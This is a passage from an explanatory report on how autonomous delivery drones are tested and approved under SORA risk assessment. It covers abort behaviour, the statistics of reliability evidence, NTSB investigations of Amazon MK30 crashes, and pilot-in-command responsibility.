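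Case notes that before flying routine cargo flights with no one on board, Joby would have to show that remote oversight can cover the safety pilot's role, and obtain approval. Joby could start with radio communication. The remote pilot speaks to air traffic control through the aircraft's own radios, so their voice presumably reaches the aircraft over a data link. If that link failed over a busy airport, the remote pilot could lose both control of the aircraft and the means of telling the controllers. On the September flight, the safety pilot could have radioed the controllers from on board.

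## Testing the abort behaviour and approving the operation

An operator that flies with no safety pilot on board needs other evidence that the operation is safe. In Europe and the UK, most of this evidence goes into a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method developed by JARUS, the regulators' group behind the autonomy scale. JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) sets a target of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours, and fewer than one collision with a crewed aircraft per 10 million hours in airspace where pilots are mostly responsible for keeping clear of each other. JARUS chose these rates to match crewed aviation. The method does not cover privacy, damage to infrastructure or, for now, collisions between two drones.

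The current edition is 2.5. EASA (2025) adopted it for the EU in September 2025 but left edition 2.0 in force, so anyone reading a European authorisation should check which edition the operator used. The UK has its own adaptation of 2.5. The CAA's *Decision to amend and adopt revised Acceptable Means of Compliance* (2026) revised that adaptation with effect from 1 October.

### Operating limits that leave room for an abort

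Weather limits should be numbers that somebody can check in flight. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) requires procedures for assessing conditions before and during the mission. The Docklands crew measured the wind only before launch.

The limits on where the drone may fly are more complicated, because they have to allow for its mistakes as well as its planned route. Suppose a delivery drone 2 metres across, with a top speed of 27 metres per second, flies at a height of 90 metres to a suburb 4 km from its base. JARUS divides the space around the drone's route into three parts.

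- The flight geography is where the drone flies normally, here a corridor 60 metres wide.
- The contingency volume surrounds the corridor. A drone that strays into it has to turn back. If the drone strays at full speed, the stopping formula for the boundary monitor (half a second of delay, braking at 3 metres per second squared, a 10-metre margin) gives a width of 145 metres on each side.
- The ground risk buffer is a strip on the ground where the drone should come down if it leaves the contingency volume. The simplest rule makes the strip as wide as the contingency volume is high, here 120 metres on each side.

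The total width is 590 metres, and the most densely populated patch in that strip determines the ground risk of the whole route.

These volumes limit what the drone can do when it aborts. The drone's holding places must all lie inside the flight geography, so the operator has to draw waiting points, detours and alternative landing spots on the map before applying. If the drone leaves the contingency volume, the operator has to end the flight at once. A narrow corridor passes over fewer people but may leave the planner no legal way round a crane. According to the CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*, UK operators flying beyond visual line of sight cannot redraw the volumes themselves, so they have to settle the corridor's width during the application.

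### One delivery route worked through the tables

JARUS's table sets the ground risk class, on a scale of 1 to 10, from the drone's size and top speed and the population density below. The drone measures 2 metres and has a top speed of 27 metres per second, so it falls in the column for aircraft up to 3 metres and 35 metres per second. If the densest patch has 3,000 people per square kilometre, the row for densities up to 5,000 applies, which gives class 6.

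The operator can lower the class, and each point taken off corresponds to roughly a tenfold cut in risk. One point comes off if the drone is unlikely to break through the roof of an ordinary house, because most people below will be indoors. A light foam drone should qualify easily, but the maker of a 78-pound drone would have to calculate whether it could break through. A parachute backed by test evidence takes off another point, which leaves class 4.

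The parachute also widens the strip. A drone that descends from 120 metres at 5 metres per second is in the air for 24 seconds, and a wind of 8 metres per second would carry it 192 metres, beyond the 120-metre buffer. With the wider buffer, the strip is 734 metres across. If that brings in a block of flats where the density exceeds 5,000, the class goes back up by one, which cancels the reduction from the parachute.

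Air risk classes run from a, where crewed aircraft are almost never present, to d. In the UK's uncontrolled airspace the starting class is c, even below 500 feet, because other aircraft may fly there unannounced. An operator with good evidence that local traffic is sparse can argue for b. In class b, JARUS expects a drone below 500 feet to avoid traffic mostly by descending quickly to a height that crewed aircraft never use. There are cranes and trees at that height, so the operator has to test how the drone handles both hazards together.

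A second table combines the two classes into a Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL) from I to VI. The hypothetical route is barely within level III.

| Version of the route | Final ground risk | Air risk | SAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 4 | b | III |
| No evidence that crewed aircraft are rare | 4 | c | IV |
| No parachute | 5 | b | IV |
| No parachute and no credit for roofs | 6 | b | V |
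| Densest patch between 5,000 and 50,000 people per km² | 5 | b | IV |

The requirements for SAIL IV are much harder to meet than those for SAIL III, because EASA expects the operator to use a drone whose design EASA has itself verified. At SAIL V, it expects a drone with a type certificate, the full approval of an aircraft design. Inspection flights are usually easier to approve. The CAA treats the air within 50 feet of a power line as airspace that crewed aircraft avoid, which can lower the air risk class to a. With the credit for roofs, the same drone over farmland with fewer than 50 people per square kilometre would be at SAIL II.

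The SAIL determines how strictly the operator must meet 17 safety objectives. At low robustness the operator declares that it meets the objective, at medium it supplies evidence, and at high a competent third party checks the result. At SAIL III, operational procedures need high robustness, but low robustness is enough for designing the aircraft for safety and reliability. These requirements seem to be the reverse of what a drone needs when its software makes the abort decisions. However, EASA's glossary defines contingency procedures to include those that the aircraft carries out itself in autonomous flights, so regulators have grounds to examine the abort rules as procedures, and should do so.

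The last calculation determines how much containment the operator needs in case the drone flies away. The area to consider extends as far as the drone could fly in three minutes, which is 4.86 km here, but JARUS sets a minimum of 5 km, so the operator uses that. The operator takes the average population density across this area, because a runaway drone could go in any direction. At SAIL III, low containment is enough if that average is below 50,000 people per square kilometre and no outdoor crowd of more than 40,000 gathers within 1 km. If a nearby stadium drew a larger crowd, the operator would need medium containment, such as an independent system that ends the flight, or would have to stop flying on match days.

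For low containment, the drone must leave its permitted volume less than once in 1,000 flight hours. In the UK, the operator can now simply declare that the drone meets this limit, according to Unmanned Airspace's *UK CAA publishes new AMC and GM for implementing the UK SORA*. Anyone judging the operation should ask for the test records behind the declaration, since the authority may not have seen them.

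This does not determine how many aircraft one person may supervise. The CAA lists multiple simultaneous operations among those that need a further application or may depend on policy it has not yet released.

### Simulated faults, staged obstacles and ordinary flights

Testing starts in simulation, where a crash does no damage. Engineers run the real flight software against a model of the aircraft and introduce faults such as cutting the link, freezing the satellite position, stopping a motor or making a height sensor read zero. Twenty such faults and hazards make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Testing every triple at six stages of the flight takes 6,840 simulated flights, or about five days at one a minute.

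Before testing, the team has to write down the right outcome of each case, including where the drone should end up, how much charge it should have left and when it should have aborted. Otherwise the tests will miss a drone that continues a mission for too long, as the Persistent Mission Runtime benchmark would have without these expected outcomes.

Simulation is good for testing combinations of conditions that somebody has listed, but it cannot produce a fault that nobody imagined. If the model of a laser sensor leaves out dust, for example, no number of runs will show how dust affects the sensor. EASA accepts simulation as proof of a contingency procedure only if the operator shows that the simulation is valid for that purpose.

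The next stage is real flights over empty ground. The team strings a wire between poles, puts a dummy at the drop point, raises a mock crane after take-off and jams the link. EASA requires the operator to identify the exact hardware and software, keep the risk to people as low as possible and still make the results representative. The last two aims conflict, because an empty field has no washing lines, reflective roofs or home Wi-Fi. The flights are also hazardous. According to Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, two Amazon drones collided in September 2024 during engine-out testing.

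The main weakness of staged flights is that teams can't run enough of them. If a drone aborts correctly in ten trials out of ten, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299. At 59 trials each, the 190 pairs would need 11,210 flights, so test teams stage the few pairs they consider likely and leave the rest to simulation.

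The last stage of testing is to fly many ordinary missions. The FAA has required this stage, which it calls durability and reliability testing, for delivery drones whose makers sought a type certificate. The maker flies representative missions, and the required hours rise with the population density below. It must complete the flights without a loss of control, a departure from the permitted area or an emergency landing outside a prepared site. It must also show that likely failures, such as a lost link or a failed motor, do not lead to a loss of control or containment. Part 108 will have its own permits and certificates.

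Large numbers of test flights reveal problems that nobody anticipated, provided those problems are common enough. Suppose the link fails on 1 flight in 1,000 and satellite positioning fails on 1 in 10,000. If the two failures are independent, they coincide on 1 flight in 10 million, or once in four and a half years at Amazon's rate of 6,000 flights a day. A campaign of 300,000 flights would have a 3% chance of including even one such flight. If a single cause such as jamming produces both failures, they will coincide far more often, but a campaign flown where nobody jams signals will not reveal this.

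### What a clean record proves

If each flight fails with probability p, the chance of n flights without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean flights. To show fewer than one failure in 100,000 flights, an operator therefore needs 300,000 clean flights, which is 50 days at 6,000 a day. One failure during the campaign raises the requirement to about 474,000 flights.

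Even a good aircraft can fail the test. A drone that fails on average once in a million flights, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300,000 flights. A company under time pressure will be tempted to argue about what counts as a failure.

Regulators apply the same formula to flight hours. EASA and the CAA's *GM1 Article 11 Annex E. Functional test based (FTB) methodology* lets an operator use failure-free test hours as credit towards several of the safety objectives. The last column is based on a small company with five drones that each fly four hours a day.

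| SAIL | Clean hours needed | Loss of control shown to be rarer than | Accepted in | Time for five drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 30 | 1 in 10 hours | EU and UK | 2 days |
| II | 300 | 1 in 100 hours | EU and UK | 15 days |
| III | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 hours | EU and UK | 5 months |
| IV | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 hours | UK only | 4 years |

EASA considers the approach infeasible at SAIL IV and above. That is fair for the small company, but if Amazon's flights average ten minutes, Amazon logs 1,000 flight hours a day and could collect 30,000 in a month.

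The SAIL III standard allows up to one loss of control in 1,000 flight hours. That is compatible with one death per million hours only if no more than one loss in 1,000 kills somebody, which the ground risk class is meant to ensure. An error in the population map or the assumed parachute performance therefore matters as much as an error in the test hours. A company flying 1,000 hours a day could meet the standard while losing control of almost one drone a day.

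Test results also depend on how loss of control is defined. Under JARUS's text, the operation is still under control if a contingency procedure can handle the situation, but under the CAA's text, the start of any automatic failsafe counts as a loss of control. Read literally, the CAA's definition means that if a drone loses its link and flies home as designed, the operator no longer has a clean record and has to investigate the root cause. This gives operators a reason to make their drones slower to abort during a test campaign. It would be better to record aborts separately, as correct, unnecessary or missed, and to judge the drone mainly on the missed ones.

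### Updates and new neighbourhoods

The formula assumes that the system and conditions are the same on every flight, but a software update changes the system. When a design changes after a failure, the CAA requires an analysis of whether the earlier hours are still valid, and the maker may have to repeat some or all of the campaign. At Amazon's rate, a company that updates its drones every fortnight collects at most 84,000 flights on one version, which is enough to show a failure rate below 1 in 28,000 but not below 1 in 100,000.

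Flight hours are also a poor measure of software reliability. They can reveal how quickly a motor wears out, but faulty code fails only on certain inputs, and every time it meets them, so flight hours test only the inputs that have come up so far. The CAA therefore tells makers to examine software in other ways as well, such as checking that tests have exercised every branch of the code or proving properties of a model of it. With little effort, an operator can also run each new version on sensor recordings from past flights, compare its decisions with the old version's, and then install it on a few aircraft before the rest. A safety monitor reduces the checking needed for planner updates, but it offers little protection when an update changes the sensor data the monitor relies on.

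A new neighbourhood changes the conditions. Suppose 300,000 clean flights include only 3,000 to streets where cables hang close to the yards. Those 3,000 flights show only that the failure rate on such streets is below 1 in 1,000, and that is the starting figure for a new site where every street is like this. EASA and the CAA let operators expand on the basis of experience. A SAIL II operator that flies 3,000 hours over areas of up to 500 people per square kilometre without losing control may move to SAIL III and areas of up to 5,000. But it must show that the denser area adds no new hazards, or address any new ones by test or analysis, and all other operating conditions must stay the same. Suburbs have more cables, pets and parked vans than farmland, so a regulator should be sceptical of an application that lists no new hazards.

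### The two MK30 crashes at Pendleton

On 16 December 2024, Amazon was testing a software update for its MK30 delivery drone at its range in Pendleton, Oregon, when two of the aircraft crashed within minutes of each other. Both fell from more than 200 feet after their propellers stopped, according to DroneDJ (2025). Nobody was hurt.

The MK30 measured its height with lidar, a sensor that times the reflection of laser pulses. DroneDJ, citing Bloomberg, says the update had made the lidar more sensitive, and the sensors then wrongly indicated that the drones were on the ground. The software therefore shut down the motors, which is the correct response to a real landing. A drone falling from 200 feet reaches the ground in about three and a half seconds, so no supervisor could have stepped in.

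The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation accidents, found that the probable cause was a wrong altitude indication from a recent software update, which led to a loss of engine power in flight. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces this finding. Bloomberg reported that rain had interfered with the lidar, but Flying disputes this, noting that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. The update is well established as the cause, but the trigger for the false readings remains uncertain.

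Earlier Amazon drones also detected landings with "squat switches", metal prongs that confirmed physical contact with the ground, but Amazon left them off the MK30, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes*. Without the switches, one faulty lidar reading was enough to stop the propellers in the air. If the lidar wrongly reported the ground on 1 flight in 100,000 and a switch wrongly closed on 1 in 100,000, and the errors were independent, both would happen together on 1 flight in 10 billion. If both signals were required, a broken switch could leave the propellers turning after a real landing, but that is much less dangerous than stopping them in the air. Air pressure could also have served as a check, since it differs by about 7 hectopascals between the ground and 200 feet, far more than the error of an ordinary barometer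 over a short flight.

Amazon paused its commercial deliveries in January 2025. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) reports that the company then published a blog post saying that dust around its Phoenix-area site could, in extremely rare cases, corrupt the altitude data. The FAA approved changes on 12 March, including some to the altitude sensing. An Amazon spokesperson declined to describe how the new system works but said it uses several sensor inputs, so that a wrong lidar reading can no longer cause an accident. By May, the company was testing and delivering again. Another MK30 had crashed at the Pendleton range on 21 February. The NTSB's *Amazon MK30, N265PA, accident occurred on February 21, 2025* (2025) classifies that accident as a collision with terrain or an object.

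The two December crashes hurt nobody because the update was being tested over a range rather than a suburb, which is the best argument for repeating that stage after every change. But the failure did not need a rare combination of conditions, and an engineer who made the lidar read zero at 60 metres in a simulator would probably have seen the motors stop. The 3/n formula also assumes independent events, whereas both crashes came from the same flaw. If every aircraft had received the update at once, the same conditions could have brought down many of them in one afternoon.

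Amazon's remedy is the right kind because it does not depend on knowing whether rain, dust or something else caused the sensor error. A regulator can check it in a single test by feeding the drone a false lidar reading of zero at full height, on the exact software version it will use over houses, and confirming that it keeps flying.

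## Investigating a crash when nobody was steering

After a crash, investigators usually start by asking what the pilot saw, what they decided and how they moved the controls. When software was flying, they have to look for those decisions in sensor data, a rule that an engineer wrote months earlier, a supervisor's screen and the maps used to plan the route. The official categories still assume a pilot. After an Amazon MK30 hit a cart in the February 2025 test at Pendleton, the NTSB (2025) gave the probable cause as the aircraft's own failure to keep clear of an obstacle, but filed the finding under a category for the pilot's control of the aircraft.

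### Five questions and the records that answer them

| Question | Records that can answer it | Who usually holds them |
|---|---|---|
| What did the aircraft sense? | Camera, radar and lidar data; the position estimate; the list of objects the software detected | The operator or the drone's maker |
| Which rule fired, or failed to fire? | Log of mode changes, planner choices and safety-monitor trips; the exact software version and settings | The operator; the maker for the source code |
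| What did the supervisor see? | Screen recording; alerts and orders with their times; staff rota | The operator |
| What did the operator know about the route? | Map version; survey pictures; inspection notes; earlier aborts and complaints at that place | The operator; map suppliers, utilities and building sites |
| What did the operator do after the first sign of trouble? | Take-off times of later flights; calls and messages; fleet-wide orders | The operator; emergency services |

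A rule that did not fire is the hardest to investigate, because most software logs only the actions it takes. If a drone is set to brake for obstacles closer than 50 metres and passes one at 52, an ordinary log has no record of it. Engineers can avoid this by logging both the measured distance and the limit on every cycle.

After a crash, engineers can feed the recorded sensor data into the same software version and see what it decides. They can then change one setting and rerun the software on the same data. This makes software easier to investigate than a pilot in one respect, since nobody can put a pilot back in the same situation with the same knowledge.

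Replaying a flight takes a lot of stored data. The MK30 has six navigation cameras, according to Idaho News 6. If each took ten one-megapixel pictures a second at one byte per pixel, a ten-minute flight would produce 36 gigabytes, and 6,000 flights a day would produce 216 terabytes. An operator could keep only the last two minutes, about 7 gigabytes, whenever a drone aborts, brakes hard, hits something or stops transmitting. The memory also has to survive the crash, so it should not sit next to the battery.

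Amazon both builds and flies the MK30, so it holds nearly all the records in the table. In an airliner crash, the manufacturer and the airline are separate companies, and each has a reason to check the other's account. Amazon's flights lack that check, so evidence from outsiders, such as a neighbour's video, is valuable even when it is imprecise. If an operator buys its drones from another company, the purchase contract should give it the logs and the right to pass them to investigators.

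### What an operator has to report

The FAA told Detroit television station WXYZ that US operators must report an incident that seriously injures someone or does more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone (*Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable*). Operators flying under an FAA exemption, as Amazon does, should also check the exemption for further reporting conditions.

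The threshold excludes many incidents. A drone that misses a cable by a foot causes no damage, so nobody has to report it. Even the Tolleson collisions, which wrecked two drones weighing more than 80 pounds each and started a battery fire, might not have been reportable under this threshold alone, because they left only paint marks on the crane.

The NTSB decides separately whether to investigate. In November 2025, an MK30 clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas. Flying magazine reports that the NTSB called the incident a "non-action event" and left it to the FAA, which opened an inquiry.

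The NTSB investigated much more thoroughly when a drone from a 2024 holiday light show in Orlando, Florida, hit a seven-year-old boy, who needed open-heart surgery. FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) summarises the final report, published on 15 September 2026. The flight area was 59 feet out of place, closer to the crowd, and the pilot had not updated the geofence before take-off. The drone hit the boy at about 45 mph. The pilot had continued the show after losing control of 43 drones, and told investigators that intervening could have created further hazards. The NTSB report answers most of the five questions, but it took well over a year and followed a severe injury.

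### Tolleson: two drones and one crane

The NTSB has a report on each of the two drones that hit a crane in Tolleson, Arizona, on 1 October 2025. Both are on NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that republishes the agency's records. In August 2026 they were still factual reports without a probable cause, and their text had not changed since Adam Report's *Amazon MK30, N791PA, and Amazon MK30, N579PA* (2025) reposted it in October 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*, the investigation is Class 3, a type that looks for the safety issues behind an accident.

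| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | The crane arrives at a building site 1.25 miles from Amazon's delivery centre |
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and finds no obstruction |
| 07:30 to 08:00 | Workers put up the crane |
| 09:40:10 | The second drone powers up and begins its checks |
| 09:47:24 | The first drone departs |
| 09:49:03 | The first drone's data stops about 150 feet west of the crane |
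| 09:56:25 | The second drone departs |
| 09:58:04 | The second drone begins to drop from about 200 feet |
| 09:58:08 | Contact with the second drone ends at about 60 feet, some 160 feet east of the crane |

Early news stories, including Bloomberg's *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025), put both collisions at about 10 a.m., the time the FAA had given. The NTSB's times are more reliable. The crane driver felt the first impact at 09:49, which matches when the first drone's data stopped. The FAA probably rounded to one time for both collisions, the second of which happened at about 09:58.

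The NTSB has not published what either drone's sensors detected. It reported that the first drone held a steady easterly heading at about 200 feet, the planned height, with no sign of an attempt to avoid the crane. At 70 mph, the drone would have covered the last 150 feet in about a second and a half. If the recording doesn't include that stretch, it could be missing a last-moment swerve, but the drone would already have been too close to stop. Weather is an unlikely explanation, since the wind was calm and visibility was 10 miles.

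The second drone much more likely came down after the impact than before it, although Flying considered the order unclear. Its descent could be mistaken for an abort, but Amazon describes its precautionary landings as slow, and this drone fell 145 feet in four seconds, when a dropped stone would take three. The drone was also flying east and had already passed the crane when contact ended.

The heights agree less well. The crane driver estimated that the boom reached about 197 feet and that both drones hit it between 150 and 165 feet, which is 35 to 50 feet below the height in their data. The driver may have misjudged, which is easy to do from the ground. If the driver was right, the drones had a height error as well as an obstacle-detection problem. The MK30 had already crashed because of false height readings. Investigators could check by measuring how far up the boom the paint marks are.

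Amazon knew the route mainly from rooftop scans, which the ground crew made in the morning and around midday. The first scan was at least half an hour before the crane was raised, and the next was hours later. But the crane had been on the site for almost an hour and a half at the time of the first scan, so a crew looking for parked cranes as well as raised ones might have found it. An investigator would also ask whether any drone flew that route between 08:00 and 09:49 and recorded the boom on camera. If one did, Amazon had the information but no process for using it.

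The most important period is the seven minutes and 22 seconds between the end of the first drone's data and the second drone's departure. The crane driver had stopped work and was examining the first strike when the second came. The NTSB has not published what Amazon's staff were doing in that time, whether an alarm sounded or what their screens showed. The staff should at least have been able to see, while the second drone was still on the ground, that the first had stopped transmitting mid-route.

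An operator can have the software stop take-offs on a route whenever a drone on it loses contact, until somebody finds out why. If a site makes 300 flights in a ten-hour day and 1 flight in 1,000 loses contact, the rule would stop a route about twice a week. A ten-minute stop across the whole site would delay about five parcels. That delay is small compared with a second collision, but a site with poor mobile coverage would need a way to tell a weak signal from a crash.

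### Amazon's statement and the new inspections

Amazon finished its own review within about a day. A spokesperson said "there wasn't an issue with the drones or the technology that supports them" (Skores, 2025, *Amazon resumes drone delivery after two of its aircraft crashed into crane*). Deliveries resumed on Friday 3 October, two days after the collisions.

The statement may be true in the narrow sense that every component worked as specified, if the designers never intended the MK30 to detect a crane boom at cruising speed. But Skores also quotes Amazon's website, which describes a "sophisticated on-board detect and avoid system" for preventing crashes. Two drones flew the same route nine minutes apart, in clear weather, and hit the same stationary crane. Either the system failed twice or it did not protect against this kind of obstacle. Either would be a significant weakness in the technology,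 but nobody outside the company can tell which it was without a detection log.

AOPA, an association of US private pilots, similarly wrote in its response to the proposed Part 108 that the two crashes suggested a systemic problem. Daleo reports in *Amazon Drone Suffers Another Crash in Texas* that such groups use these crashes to argue against relying on automated detect-and-avoid systems instead of human observers. The crashes are good evidence about on-board detection of things that do not broadcast their position, but they provide little evidence about how well a drone avoids aircraft that do.

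Amazon added what it called "enhanced visual landscape inspections" to look for moving obstructions such as cranes. It has not published how often staff make them, from where, or whether a sighting automatically closes a route. The frequency matters because workers put up this crane in no more than half an hour. Hourly scans could leave a new crane undetected for nearly an hour, and in that time a site flying 30 missions an hour might send several drones towards it. The inspections can only supplement the on-board sensors because they depend on a person spotting every new obstacle in time.

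### Huntington Woods: a cable above the drop point

At about 4:30 p.m. on 20 November 2026, an MK30 drone left a bottle of shampoo in a back garden in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit. The customer, Jim Brennan, noticed that the drone was under a wire. It rose into the wire, a fibre-optic cable, lost a propeller and came down on the neighbour's garage, hurting nobody. The FAA's preliminary report, quoted by Mint, adds that the drone became entangled in power lines. According to Virgilio's *Drone Amazon urta i cavi e precipita sul tetto*, the drone steadied itself after hitting the first cable and then hit a second. The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable* (2026) reports that the electricity company briefly cut power to a nearby home so that crews could remove the drone.

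The FAA said on 23 November that it would investigate the crash. Michigan Public's *After drone crash-lands on Metro Detroit rooftop, federal regulators are gathering information* reported that the NTSB was gathering information but had not decided whether to open a formal investigation. Two days later, Attack of the Fanboy's *Why did an Amazon drone crash in Huntington Woods, Michigan?* (2026) reported the same. Aviation Week has since described both agencies as investigating, though for the NTSB this may mean only that it is gathering information. Neither agency appears to have published findings by early December.

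Amazon says the MK30 can navigate around things like clotheslines that satellite pictures miss, according to Head Topics' *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Michigan garage after dropping off shampoo*. A fibre-optic cable is about as thin as a clothesline, so an investigator would ask why the sensors did not detect this one. The sensors may not have been able to see the cable from below, although the Pendleton aircraft did detect a drone that a tester flew above it. The light may also have made the cable harder to see, since the sun was about half an hour from setting. Brennan said that the drone kicked up dust and leaves, which could have obscured the cameras.

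The flight track would help explain how the drone came to be under the cable. A drone that descends vertically through clear air and climbs back through the same column cannot hit a fixed cable, barring small position errors. It may have moved sideways before climbing, or narrowly missed the cable on the way down. If it moved sideways, the remedy is a rule that the drone must leave the way it came. If it narrowly missed the cable, every earlier delivery to that spot may also have been a near miss, and Amazon needs to move the drop point.

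Amazon's Waco drone had hit an internet cable in the same way a year earlier, as it rose after a delivery. Fox Business' *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable* (2025) reports that the drone came down slowly and landed with damaged propellers. Amazon itself reported the strike to the FAA, but it has not said publicly what it changed afterwards. An investigator at Huntington Woods should therefore ask for the Waco review and any software or survey changes that followed, to check whether the same problem remained unsolved.

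Michael Healander, whose company Airspace Link helps coordinate drone traffic, including Amazon's, told WXYZ that some low-altitude locations are not mapped well enough. He suggested putting more detection equipment on the aircraft. Asking customers about overhead cables when they choose a drop point would be cheaper. Brennan could see the wire from the ground but had no way to warn the drone.

### Richardson: a wall at low speed

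On 4 February 2026, an Amazon MK30 hit an apartment building in Richardson, a Dallas suburb where the company had started deliveries in December, according to Fox Business' *Amazon Prime Air drone crashes into Texas apartment building*. According to AVweb's *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building*, a resident who was filming said the drone seemed to move slowly towards the building before pieces fell off and it crashed. Amazon said the drone was in vertical flight when it crashed, BGR's *Amazon Drone Failed Miserably And Crashed Into An Apartment Building* (2026) reports. The building had minor damage and nobody was injured. Amazon said it was investigating but does not seem to have published a cause, and AeroXplorer's *Amazon Prime Air MK30 Drone Strikes Richardson Texas Apartment Building* (2026) reported that the NTSB had not opened a formal investigation.

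The most likely explanations for the other collisions do not fit this one. A wall is much larger than a cable, and it was presumably on Amazon's map. The drone was also flying slowly enough to stop, since at 3 metres per second, with braking of 3 metres per second squared, it would need only 1.5 metres.

An investigator would compare records of the drone's actual position, its estimated position and the direction the software commanded it to move. If the estimate was several metres off, the software may have steered correctly for the wrong position. If the estimate was right and the software commanded a movement towards the wall, the fault was in the planner or the obstacle detection. If the software commanded the drone away from the wall and it drifted there anyway, the cause was probably wind or a motor. Each cause needs a different remedy, so a public statement that the drone "was in vertical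 flight" does not help another operator prevent a similar crash.

### What better abort rules and supervisors could have prevented

These accounts cover five collisions, including the one at Waco. In at least three of them, at Tolleson and Huntington Woods, nothing published suggests that the software recognised the obstacle in time to abort. Better maps, more recent inspections or wider margins would have helped there, but better abort rules would not.

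Two of the collisions also happened after the delivery was complete. Abort rules for delivery concentrate on the approach and the drop, when a parcel is at stake, but the drone also needs a separate condition that it must meet to continue climbing away. If it cannot confirm that the air above it is clear, it can land in the garden and wait for someone to collect it. This inconveniences the customer, but the drone is already low and over ground it has just checked.

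A supervisor could clearly have prevented only one of the five, the second collision at Tolleson, by stopping a take-off. The cable strikes happened too quickly for anyone to intervene. At Richardson, someone watching the camera picture might have had a few seconds to act, but Amazon says that nobody watches a live feed. For this kind of flying, supervisors are more useful for noticing that something has happened to one aircraft and protecting the next than for rescuing the first. Amazon has not said publicly whether its flight monitors have the authority to do this or how quickly they are expected to act.

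The Orlando crash shows that supervisors also need permission to stop. The pilot later told investigators that another five or ten minutes of pushing back and repeating the checklist might have prevented the crash. The company now requires two certified pilots at every show and has someone independent verify the settings. The Docklands crew also launched under pressure from a client and a fixed time window.

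### The near misses and refused routes that nobody counts in public

These five collisions cannot show how often abort logic works, because successful aborts rarely make the news. When a drone detects a crane and turns back, the parcel arrives late and the company perhaps records the event in a log. Judging the system requires knowing how many obstacles it met and how many it handled correctly.

Even the number of collisions is uncertain. Amazon says it has delivered hundreds of thousands of packages in 2026. If that means 400,000 flights, the two collisions with structures described here, at Richardson and Huntington Woods, amount to one per 200,000 flights, or about one every 33 days at the current rate of flying. The true rate could be higher, because people nearby filmed both collisions and a video of the Waco strike also reached the press, so collisions that nobody filmed may be missing.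 WXYZ reports that sources familiar with Amazon's programme described an earlier emergency in Michigan, which Amazon has not confirmed. The Machine Record, a public register of incidents with commercial robots, bases its Huntington Woods entry on four press reports and does not link to any document from a regulator.

Operators and regulators could learn much faster from near misses than from collisions. By the 3/n formula, showing that the collision rate has fallen below 1 in 200,000 flights takes 600,000 flights without a collision, or 100 days at 6,000 flights a day. If there are 50 near misses for every collision, near misses occur on 1 flight in 4,000, and showing that their rate has fallen below that takes 12,000 flights without one, or two days. This works only if near misses and collisions have the same causes, so that reducing one reduces the other.

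A drone cannot log a near miss with a cable it never detected. A company that counted only the near misses its drones logged would undercount them where the sensors are weakest. It would have to find the rest afterwards, by comparing flight tracks with a more detailed survey or by having people check a sample of the camera pictures.

Refused routes and drops are easier to count, because the software has to record a reason in order to act. If companies published the number of refusals per thousand flights, broken down by reason, outsiders could compare operators and spot changes. A company whose refusals fell by half after a software update, while it flew over the same streets, would have to explain whether its drones had become better at finding safe routes or its software now allowed more risk. Companies might fear that high numbers would make them look unsafe, although a drone that refuses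 often may be the more careful one. Regulators could reduce that fear by requiring the same figures from every company.

After two fatal crashes involving Ford's partly automated driving system, the NTSB called for requirements on crash data recording and automatic crash notification. Similar requirements for delivery drones would ensure that collisions are recorded, but near misses and refusals would need a separate rule because neither involves a crash.

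## Assigning legal responsibility for the flight

After investigators establish why a drone crashed, regulators and courts must decide who is legally responsible. Under a long-standing aviation rule, every flight has one pilot in command, who is responsible for its safety and has the final say on how to fly it, even while someone else holds the controls. The rule suits an aircraft with a cockpit because the pilot can refuse to take off, see most hazards, and divert or land, and will probably be hurt if the flight goes wrong.

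US regulations divide responsibility for an airline flight between the pilot and the company. The company has "operational control", meaning authority over starting, conducting or ending a flight, and its dispatcher shares responsibility with the pilot for planning and releasing it. As software takes over decisions the pilot would make in the air, lawmakers are mostly increasing the company's share of responsibility.

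### Part 107 and the pilot who does not fly

The FAA carried the old rule over to drones in Part 107, its 2016 regulations for aircraft under 55 pounds. A remote pilot in command, who must hold an FAA certificate, is directly responsible for the flight and has final authority over it. The pilot must check the drone and the area before take-off, make sure the drone would not put people in undue danger if it went out of control, and fly only one aircraft at a time. According to course notes from Penn State, the pilot must be able to see the aircraft throughout the flight, even when not looking at it.

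Rupprecht Law's *Beyond Line of Sight Drone Operations* explains that the pilot must be able to tell which way the drone is tilted, how high it is and where it is heading. A drone 9 inches across is only a dot at 2,578 feet, so seeing it at that distance is not enough. Because drones now broadcast their identity and position, an FAA lawyer could prove a breach of this requirement by measuring the distance from pilot to drone.

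These duties assume that someone is watching one aircraft and can change what it does. Suppose the first collision at Tolleson had happened under Part 107, with an employee named as remote pilot in command. That employee would have had final authority over a drone that was flying itself, out of sight, towards an unmapped crane. The engineer who set the obstacle limits and the manager who decided how often to scan for cranes had more influence on the outcome, but Part 107 has no role for either of them. Naming a pilot gives the regulator a certificate to suspend, but it can leave most of the blame with the person least able to prevent the accident.

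Companies have so far worked around these rules with waivers and exemptions, one operation at a time. The training company Pilot Institute gives the example of a pipeline operator with 20 waivers for its inspections.

### The roles in Part 108

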